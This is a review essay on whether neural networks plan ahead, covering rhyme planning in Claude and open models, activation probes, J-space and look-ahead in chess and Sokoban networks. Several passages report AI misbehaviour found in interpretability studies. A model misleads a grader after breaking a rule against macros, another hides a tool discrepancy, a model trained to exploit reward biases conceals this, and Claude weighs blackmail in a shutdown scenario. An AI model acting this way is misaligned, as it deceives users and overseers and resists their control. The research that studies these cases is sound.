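The larger models usually showed little sign of a plan when they began the second line. Near its end, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse became active. These made the models attend to the end of the first line, where they had already stored the rhyming sound, and retrieve it in time to choose the last word.

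To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a new one. The larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, and the words before it changed too. The researchers then removed the last word from both the original and the changed lines and let the model complete them, still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme equally often with both sets of lines, so the changed words apparently did not make the new rhyme more likely.

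A few signs of preparation appeared over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a word like "night" was active shortly before the word, perhaps to set up "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in children's stories, larger models sometimes produced a whole phrase that fit, such as "had a recurring dream". Whether this worked depended on how strongly they boosted the feature.

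### Information at the line break

A model can store information about a rhyme at the line break without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme clearly better than one at the next token. In the Gemma family, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

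They then used activation patching, which replaces a model's activations at one position with those from another prompt. For example, they ran the model on a first line ending in "fright", inserted activations from the same line ending in "fear", and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". They used five pairs of lines and 20 completions of each. These are the rates for the new rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position:

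| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. Its rhyme depended on the activations at the last word of the first line in earlier layers, then on those at the line break from around layer 30 of 62. Patching the best single layer at the line break produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of lines. Patching just five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57% of the time.

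The figures for the last word are not evidence of planning. Replacing every layer's activations at "fright" with those for "fear" is almost the same as editing the text, so even a model that improvised would change its rhyme. Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme, not whether the earlier words prepared for it. Their experiment shows where each model reads the rhyme from. The models that read it directly from the last word might still plan their lines and use that word to retrieve the sound.

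The probe results call for the same caution, because attention at the line break naturally picks up information about the word just before it. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B both had this information at the line break but made almost no use of it.

### Reading Claude's plan in words

Anthropic has since tried translating activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction, and the trained pairs captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

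For Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku, descriptions of the activations at the line break after "grab it" mentioned "rabbit" and "habit". Anthropic presents this as a case of the model planning its rhyme. The descriptions alone would be poor evidence for that, because they also mentioned earlier lines of verse that weren't in the prompt, and the model that writes the descriptions could guess a likely rhyme from "carrot" and "grab it".

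Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of the model's activations, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and used the difference to steer Opus 4.6 only at the line break. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But steering worked only about half the time, and some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

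The change of rhyme shows that activations at the line break can influence the last word. It is weaker evidence that Opus 4.6 builds the line around that word, since "like a" stayed in place when the last word changed from "rabbit" to "mouse". The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made "mouse" more likely everywhere. When the researchers replaced the whole activation instead of adding a difference, Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently ended its line with "mouse", but Opus 4.6's ending did not change. They suggest that Opus 4.6 may keep its plan in a different layer or spread it over several tokens.

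In another of their examples, Opus 4.6 kept a result for longer than a line of verse. A user told the model to answer an arithmetic question by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and when it wrote its reply, it attended to them more than to the tool's result.

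Opus 4.6 had therefore kept an unwritten answer through a tool call and used it afterwards. This is not quite a plan, because nothing suggests that the model called the tool intending to ignore it. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the conflict then and had not planned to mislead the user.

A more worrying case involved Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. It was told not to use macros in a program but used one anyway, then added a variable indicating that it had not. Descriptions of its activations mentioned misleading a grader, which the model never wrote about. If the descriptions are accurate, the activations represented the purpose of a step that the model didn't explain in its text.

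This method would be hard to use on plans that last for days. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that describing the activation at every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An agent can write far more than that in a single task, so researchers have to guess which tokens to examine.

### Why the results differ

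Several of the apparent disagreements arise because the studies looked for different things. Nainani and colleagues looked for a specific word, "habit", and found no plan for it in a model with two billion parameters. Maar and colleagues looked for a sound, and found planning in models half that size. Both results are possible if small models can keep track of a rhyme without having chosen the word. The weak effect of steering towards "night" or "light" fits this explanation, as do the features in Qwen-3, many of which represented only a vowel or a final consonant.

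The disagreement about Qwen-3's couplets is harder to settle. Maar and colleagues found that the earlier words in its lines led up to the rhyme, and Hanna and Ameisen found that they did not. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before testing the second, so the model could no longer look up the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model during their test, which may have hidden a small contribution from the words of the line. But "more often than chance" is a low standard, and similar subject matter can help a model meet it. Qwen-3 probably prepares for its rhymes a little, but much less than Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the rabbit example.

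Larger models generally planned better, both in Qwen-3 and in the wider set of open models, but size is clearly not the only factor. Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break, while the much larger Llama-3-70B did not. Maar and colleagues found the same reliance in Gemma2 9B, and nobody has yet explained why these two Gemma models differ from the rest. Instruction training also tends to strengthen the effects, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may too.

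Whether researchers find evidence of planning can depend on which token they examine. A researcher who looked only at the line break would conclude that Llama-3-70B had no usable information about the rhyme, but the model was using that information from one token earlier. Lindsey and colleagues had a clearer case because the "rabbit" features were active at the line break and then inactive until features for saying the word appeared at the end of the line.

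Strong interventions can also create effects that wouldn't occur naturally. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for a new rhyme by seven, and some of Nainani and colleagues' interventions made the output nonsensical. Maar and colleagues used differences close to those between real lines, and Ma and Rui used activations the model had produced itself. These last two methods are less likely to force a model into an unfamiliar state, but they can't isolate the word "rabbit" as precisely as methods that use features.

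### What one planned line establishes

The rabbit example is a counterexample to the strongest sceptical claim, that a model's strategies vanish at each step. Claude had represented the last word of a line before writing the first word, and changing that representation changed the words in between. Those words did not state the plan, and no outside program stored it. The plan still depended on the text in the sense that Claude could have worked it out again from the first line, but Claude did not need to.

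Maar and colleagues found planning in open base models too, and the base version of Gemma-2-2B planned its programs. Training that consists mainly of next-token prediction can evidently produce some preparation for later words, so Claude's ability may not have come entirely from later training in writing good answers.

Most of these plans extend only six to eight tokens ahead, towards a single, fairly obvious target, so they fall well short of the dynamic planning in the sceptic's third premise. The sceptic asks whether a model can keep its goal and change the steps, but when the researchers took away "rabbit", Claude changed its goal to "habit".

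Hanna and Ameisen come closest to testing whether a model can adjust its wording to reach a planned word. When they forced models to continue after the wrong article, such as "a" where "accountant" needed "an", the best models still produced the intended noun 30% to 40% of the time. But they did not make the article fit, for example by writing "a qualified accountant". A fairer test would force an awkward word into the middle of a line of verse and check whether the model could reword the rest to reach its planned rhyme.

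Eight tokens is not necessarily the furthest ahead a model can plan. Researchers chose couplets because they know where the target word will appear and what it should sound like. A plan for an essay or a program may have no single word that researchers can suppress, and today's methods are much worse at finding such plans.

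## How far ahead activations reveal the text

Most prose has no rhyme to aim for, so researchers usually try to predict later text from a model's activations at one point. These predictions can reach well beyond the six to eight tokens of a planned couplet. They are weaker evidence of planning, though, because a successful prediction doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### From the next token to the next paragraph

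In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to read upcoming text from the activations of GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. They gave it "Madison Square Garden is located in" and copied the activations from one layer at the word "in". They put them into a run of the same model on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about". If the model continued with "New York City", the copied activations must have carried information about more than one token.

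The method worked best when ten artificial tokens, tuned for the purpose, replaced the unrelated prompt. It then recovered the token after next about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing from the preceding token alone. But Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and they supplied that token before trying to recover the one after it (for example, "New" before "York"). Accuracy was 95% where the model was most confident of its next token and 26% where it was least confident, so much of the success probably came from text that was easy to predict. The tests covered at most four tokens ahead, counting the next one.

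Dong and colleagues used probes to try to predict features of a response before the model had written any of it. In one task, the model continued a story by introducing an animal, and the probe predicted which of four animals it would be. In another, the model gave a reason before answering a multiple-choice question, and the probe predicted the answer. The probes beat chance on both tasks in models with seven or eight billion parameters. Within a model family, they generally did better on larger models.

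The animal or the answer was usually only about a sentence away, because the story prompt asked for a single sentence and the multiple-choice prompt asked for a reason "in one short sentence".

Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the response. The probes' accuracy for the animal fell in the middle of the response and recovered towards the end. They suggest that a model first outlines its response, then concentrates on local wording, and finally settles the details. But the information may have stayed at the end of the prompt, where attention could retrieve it later. The planned "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku was likewise missing from the activations at most words of its line.

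Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, looked for the next paragraph in the activations at the paragraph break before it. They used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, and tried two methods. One copies the activations into a run of the same model with no other text and lets it write. The other converts the activations into a numerical summary of the coming paragraph, which a separate program turns back into words. They then scored how similar the result was in meaning to the paragraph Llama had actually written, with 1 as the highest score:

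| How the text was produced | Similarity |
|---|---|
| From a blank prompt | 0.20 |
| From copied activations | 0.43 |
| From the first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| From converted activations | 0.55 |
| From the full context, written again | 0.82 |

The activations were therefore about as informative as the first five tokens. They mostly revealed the subject. With the conversion method, 76% of the recovered paragraphs were at least in a related field, but only 3% matched the real one in moderate detail. Copying recovered that much detail in 15% of cases, though it missed the subject more often.

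The same approach did poorly when Pochinkov and colleagues used it to recover an outline of a whole document from the activations at the end of the prompt. Only 24% of the recovered outlines shared even minimal detail with the real ones. The researchers suspect that a model this small does not plan on that scale.

They also tested when information about a new paragraph appears in a model's activations. Gemma 2 9B wrote pairs of paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture, and the researchers copied its activations at each token near the break. Similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model plans a paragraph only when it is about to write it.

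That conclusion may be too strong. Activations copied from the middle of a sentence will mostly lead the model to finish that sentence, whatever it is going to write afterwards. In a related experiment, the prompt named both topics in advance, so the model could have looked up the second one through attention when it reached the break. The result does suggest that Gemma doesn't keep the next topic in its activations at every token, which it had little need to do.

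### Whether probes read the prompt or a plan

These probes may only be recovering information from the prompt. Pochinkov and colleagues used prompts that gave a title, a list of topics and an approximate length, so anyone could predict the article's subject and some of its outline from the prompt alone.

Dong and colleagues partly answer this objection. They trained probes on one collection of stories or maths problems and tested them on another, and the probes still beat their baselines. The probes are therefore unlikely to have relied on quirks of one collection, but they could still have relied on features that prompts in both collections share, such as how difficult a problem looks. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether the information the probes detect influences what the model writes.

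A better control uses a task in which the obvious features of the prompt don't help with the prediction. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this control when they trained small networks to predict the length of a chain of thought from the activations at the first few tokens. The predictions were good when the task was to decide whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list. But a longer list takes longer to count, and the prompt shows how long the list is.

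In another task, the model had to decide whether two points lay on the same loop of connections. The length of the reasoning depends on how far apart the points are, which is hard to see without tracing the route. Predictions of this length became unreliable. The early activations apparently reflected the size of the problem more than any estimate of the work ahead. Dong and colleagues' results on length may have a similar explanation.

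Changing the activations is a more direct test, and the animal in a story mostly failed it when Hanna and Ameisen tried.

### A rough guess and a worked-out answer

Tele-Lens, a method developed by Xu and colleagues, uses the activations at a single token in a chain of thought to predict the final answer, the total length or the next eight tokens. They applied it to two models on 12 kinds of task, from general knowledge to competition mathematics. One model was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and the other was a Qwen model with seven billion parameters that they trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. They expected the smaller model to reason more directly and so to show the most planning that the tasks would allow.

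On the even-or-odd task, chance is 50%. These are the average probabilities that Tele-Lens gave to the correct answer:

| Point in the chain of thought | Trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-to-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-to-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The whole list was in the prompt, so either model could have looked ahead to the last digit. A transformer can in principle solve this problem without writing anything first, because it is the same problem as the light switch flicked a thousand times. But both models were close to chance when they had to answer directly. For the loops, too, the answer became readable only once the model had traced a full loop or found a route.

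For general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the answer was often partly predictable from activations at the first few tokens of the chain of thought. If these activations held the result of silent reasoning, a probe should predict the answer from them about as well as the model does with its written reasoning. In almost every task, the probe did worse than that, and worse even than the model when it answered directly with no reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough guess based on recognising the kind of question, not a worked-out path to the answer.

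The comparison supports them, but it concerns only whether the model has the answer. A person about to add up a bill plans to go down the column, even though they don't yet know the total. Models evidently follow this kind of procedure on the even-or-odd task, and their later tokens were easier to predict on tasks with such a regular procedure. Chance-level prediction of the answer is therefore good evidence that the models have not done the work in advance, but we can infer little from it about whether they have settled on a method.

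Predictions of the text itself quickly became inaccurate. In the trained model, the network's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for only the next two tokens, and the model was already about to write the first of those. Results for Qwen3-32B were worse. Xu and colleagues describe the planning horizon of language models as "myopic".

Exact wording is a strict test of a plan, however, because a model can be committed to checking a calculation and still have dozens of ways to begin the sentence. Tele-Lens also examines one token at a time, so it would miss a plan stored at an earlier position and retrieved through attention. These two limitations partly explain why Xu and colleagues found a horizon of two tokens while Pochinkov and colleagues found information about a whole paragraph. The subject of a text can be readable much earlier than its wording, which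 is unsettled almost until the model writes it.

### Grammars, routes and alternatives

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues try to do without probes, because a probe can learn things that the model itself never works out. They compress all the activations from the prompt into one of a limited number of codes, A, and the final activations at a later token into another code, B. They then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate the mutual information:

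I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the proportion of cases in which A has the value a and B has the value b. If the two codes are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. The total is higher when one code reveals more about the other.

Researchers trained small models, built like the smallest version of GPT-3, on two artificial tasks. In the first, the models wrote sentences in an invented grammar, and the information in the prompt activations about the models' later choices fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the second, the models had to find a route between two points in a network, and the information did not fade in the same way. On short routes, with two intermediate points, the prompt activations carried more information about the second point than about the first. This could mean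 that the model works backwards from the goal, which is also the easiest way to solve the star graph.

So the horizon depends on the task, and a model that has a horizon of only a few tokens in one setting may have a longer one in another. But the objection about the prompt also applies to this method. The connections in the prompt determine which routes are correct, so activations that merely recorded the prompt would also carry some information about later points. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues accept that mutual information does not directly measure planning and use it only for comparisons.

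Their test for alternative routes is more convincing because it controls for the possibility that the activations merely record the network's connections. Each network contained two correct routes and a decoy that did not solve the problem. The three routes shared no intermediate points. For problems the model solved, they compared how much the prompt activations revealed about the decoy and about the correct route the model did not take. If the activations recorded only the connections, they should reveal both of these routes equally well.

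| Routes | Training | Information about unused route ÷ decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models had apparently done some work on both correct routes before writing either. This work was not necessarily a search in which the model compares where its options lead, because a model could raise the ratio just by marking the points close to the goal. The advantage was also much smaller for routes with four intermediate points than for routes with two.

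Training on several tokens at once helped the models solve long routes, in line with the star-graph results, but had little effect on how far ahead their activations revealed the text. Information about later tokens faded slightly more slowly in the grammar task and was a little more even along the long routes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference between multi-token and next-token training, and the task had a much larger effect.

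### Answers settled before the reasoning is written

If a model has an answer before it writes its reasoning, the reasoning may only justify that answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues raised this possibility in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose "(A)" on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning supported the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern.

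This shows that written reasoning can leave out the real cause of an answer. It doesn't show that the answer came first, because the pattern might have biased each step of the reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues later found better evidence of that in one case, where Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested.

Xu and colleagues tested how often the reasoning could be skipped. They had a model write the first five tokens of its chain of thought, then measured Tele-Lens's confidence in the final answer. If the confidence was high enough, they stopped the reasoning and made the model answer directly. With a strict threshold, this happened for 16.2% of common-sense questions with Qwen3-32B, 12.4% of broad knowledge questions, 1.2% of graduate-level science questions and none of the even-or-odd problems. Average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage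 points. The trained 7B model could skip the reasoning more often, on 40.2% of the common-sense questions.

For a minority of easy questions, the written reasoning made little difference to the result. This doesn't show that the answer was settled early. Even on the simpler tasks, the prediction of the final answer stabilised only near the end of the reasoning, so the model could presumably still have changed its answer. To show that it was settled, researchers would need to alter the reasoning partway and find that the answer stayed the same.

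Qwen3-32B's chains of thought often run to thousands of tokens, so an answer fixed early could last a long time. But the question stays in the context window, and the model can therefore guess an easy answer again at any point. The even-or-odd problems are better evidence about plans that require several steps of thought, and in those problems the answer appeared only with the last written step.

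### Content that Claude holds for later

In July 2026 Anthropic published a study of its own models that looks at a different kind of content. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for words that a model is in a position to say, whether or not it is about to say them. If h is an activation in layer ℓ at position t, they calculate

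J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Each term measures how much a small change in the activation would alter the last layer's output at the same position or at a later position t′. They average this over a thousand ordinary texts. With J_ℓ, they can list the words that any activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. "J-space" is their name for the part of the activations that these words describe. It comes from the Jacobian, the mathematical name for this kind of derivative.

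In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The model copied the sentence correctly, but partway through "crookedly", the top word read from its activations was "orange" in several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. These words almost never appeared without the instruction.

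Another experiment shows how such content can stay in the activations until the model uses it. The researchers told Claude that they might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it noticed. While Claude read this message, they added the pattern for "lightning". Claude named lightning only when it reached the point in its reply where it had to report the thought. Correct reports depended on a small group of attention heads that carry J-space content between tokens. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of heads, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%.

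In both cases the researchers had supplied the content or asked for it. In a more natural example, a user mentions having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain is gone. Claude's activations represented "unsafe" and "dangerous" at the word "is", before the user's question. With a safe dose of 1,000 mg, they represented "safely" and "safe". The base version of the model, trained only to predict text, showed neither reaction at that point, though it later gave a similar answer. Training a model as an assistant seems to make these reactions appear earlier.

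The effect of later text on earlier activations can also change what a model does. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on these reflections. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, in situations where an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they suppressed the ethical words that training had added to the J-space, the score rose to 0.22. Training the model on text it might write later had changed how it behaved before that point, as we would expect from the derivation for "Lisbon".

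The J-space typically holds only about 25 active word patterns at a given point, many of them near-synonyms. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any time. If the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. This limits Claude less than it would limit a person, because attention can still reach the activations at earlier tokens.

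Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude uses the J-space to plan strategies that may be unrelated to its immediate task. The study's evidence for strategies is weaker than its evidence for single ideas. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the model down. Words such as "leverage" and "threat" appeared in the J-space before the model had written anything. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, so the words are evidence that it represented blackmail as an option, but not that it chose it.

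When researchers suppressed words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model's behaviour changed, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, so recognising the test had evidently helped to restrain it. But the researchers suppressed these words at every token, including while the model wrote, so the result doesn't show that it made its decision in advance.

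A model trained to pursue a particular goal better illustrates how a long-term goal might persist. Researchers in an earlier project had trained it to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space at the start of its responses, even when the user had only asked for 17 times 23. They never appeared in a version without this training. Such a goal does not have to survive from one conversation to the next, because the weights produce it again each time. Gurnee and colleagues show only that the words are present, not that they influence how the model handles a multiplication.

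A list of words is also a poor description of a plan. The words "passport", "taxi" and "airport" would not show the order of the steps, or whether the model intended to take the taxi or avoid it. The method covers only concepts named by a single token, and some well-practised behaviour bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that every sophisticated plan would appear there. When they suppressed much of the J-space, Claude's performance on school mathematics problems fell far less if it could write out its steps, which suggests that the written steps replaced much of the computation in the J-space.

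The distances in these studies are hard to compare directly, since an exact word is much harder to predict than a topic:

| Study | Model | What the activations revealed | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-J-6B | Exact tokens | Up to four tokens, counting the next |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, up to 72B | An animal in a story or a multiple-choice answer | About one sentence |
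| Pochinkov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Subject of the next paragraph, with little detail | One paragraph |
| Xu and colleagues | Trained 7B Qwen model | Exact tokens of a chain of thought | About two tokens, counting the next |
| Xu and colleagues | Same model and Qwen3-32B | Answer to even-or-odd problems | Nothing until the last digit is counted |
| Xu and colleagues | Same two models | Rough guess at answers to knowledge questions | From the start of the chain of thought |
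| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Small GPT-3-style models | Later choices in an invented grammar | Mostly gone after ten tokens |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Same kind of model | Points along a route | Up to four intermediate points |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | An idea held during another task | Within a copied sentence |

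## Look-ahead in networks that play games

Researchers can look inside a game-playing network for specific future moves because a chess puzzle, unlike an essay, has a best line of play that an engine can work out. Some of these networks choose a move in a single forward pass, so researchers can also use them to test Newport's claim that a feedforward network can never simulate the future.

### The third move in Leela

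Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine. It normally combines a neural network with a program that tries out lines of play, but the network can also play alone. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Given a board, it assigns a probability to every legal move in one pass. A similar network playing this way has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, well above those of most amateurs.

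In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for future moves in the activations of Leela, a chess-playing network. They count each player's turn as one move, so Leela makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 difficult ones. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller network gave any of the winning moves more than 10% probability, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, because otherwise the third move would be hard to predict. In one of the remaining puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

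For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly different board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They picked changes that stopped Leela from choosing the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network, which suggests that the change mattered for a subtle reason. They then patched activations from the altered board into Leela's run on the original, one square and layer at a time. They measured how far each patch reduced the log odds of the correct first move, log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of that move.

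At layer 10, replacing the activations at the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to about 37%. In the example, Leela's decision to put a knight on g6 depended heavily on what it had computed about h4.

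One attention head carries much of this information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks, and they seem to help work out what a piece could do after the third move.

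A simple probe could also predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random parameters. The board determines the answer, so some of the usual doubts about probes apply, but the low score on the random copy means that the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. The 92% figure covers only puzzles that Leela solved and in which the opponent's reply was largely forced. In 83% of these puzzles, the reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Most of the effects were weaker in the other 17%.

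### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Altering the activations at the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied widely between types. The seventh move, Leela's fourth, seems to be close to the limit of how far Leela looks ahead. A probe could predict that move's square only slightly better from Leela than from a random network.

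The attention head that links the third move to the first also responds to the fifth and seventh. Its response depends more on the pattern of squares than on the move number. For instance, it responds strongly when the opponent captures on the square Leela has just moved to and Leela then moves elsewhere, wherever in the line this happens. Leela has apparently learned a general method for such sequences rather than a separate rule for each distance.

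Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz used 609 puzzles in which Leela gave about equal probability to two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is close to the evidence needed to claim that Leela searches, because its choice of first move depended on later moves in each line.

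*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer Leela network handles its candidate moves largely separately. The 100 most influential features for each of its two leading moves overlapped by only 7% on average. The network therefore seems to develop several options in parallel, though this doesn't show whether it compares them.

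### Checkmates that Leela misses

Leela can find the right move internally and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela would have played the winning move if it had stopped at an intermediate layer, but chose a different move at the final layer. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

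The same tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles. Leela still represented the third move, and that representation still supported the winning first move. But the last layers shifted towards safe play, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move (neither a check nor a capture). When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, similar steering raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

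Leela's network learns to predict how often a search program examines each move. When the researchers ran that search on the puzzles the network missed, it devoted an average of 93% of its visits to the right move, so the training objective did not cause the errors. They attribute the errors to cautious habits that the network learned, which suit ordinary games but which it also applied where a sacrifice was correct.

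Lin and colleagues describe an even simpler failure. White could give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but Leela gave this move 29% probability and another capture 36%. Removing a white pawn that was irrelevant to the checkmate raised the probability of the checkmating move to 92%. A program that reliably checked every move one step ahead would have found the checkmate with or without that pawn. Look-ahead is therefore one of several influences on Leela's choice of move, and the others can outweigh it.

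### Intended paths in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Two teams studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the rules or a search program. It runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps its internal state for the next move.

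Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the part of this state that corresponds to each square. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter the square, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes given only the board did much worse.

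To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long way round, and 200 where a box could. The network normally took the short way. They steered its state so that it represented never using the short route and starting along the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network then solved by the long route, with the results for random changes of similar size in brackets:

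| Layer steered | Player's route | Box's route |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| Second | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| Third | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used harder, standard levels. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. They could steer a box in a chosen direction 49% of the time. Because some directions would have trapped the box, they also measured how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, which was 82.5% of the time.

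When Bush and colleagues stopped steering the Sokoban network towards a worse route, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. They also give examples in which walls appear or disappear partway through a level and the represented route changes. This is much closer to dynamic planning than the couplet experiments, where Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced its target word, because the Sokoban network keeps the same goal and finds other steps towards it.

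### Why waiting helps

The represented plan is often incomplete at the start of a level. When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, the routes they read from its state better predicted what it later did. This benefit from extra time emerged during training together with the representations of the routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving the network six extra steps before it moved raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it did not wait. Waiting gave it time to extend its plan before making a move it could not undo.

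The network had also learned on its own to gain time for planning. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments. Making the network wait six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, these networks often did so instead of circling.

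### How the network finds a path

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in this sense, partly because they could not find any representation of a plan's value.

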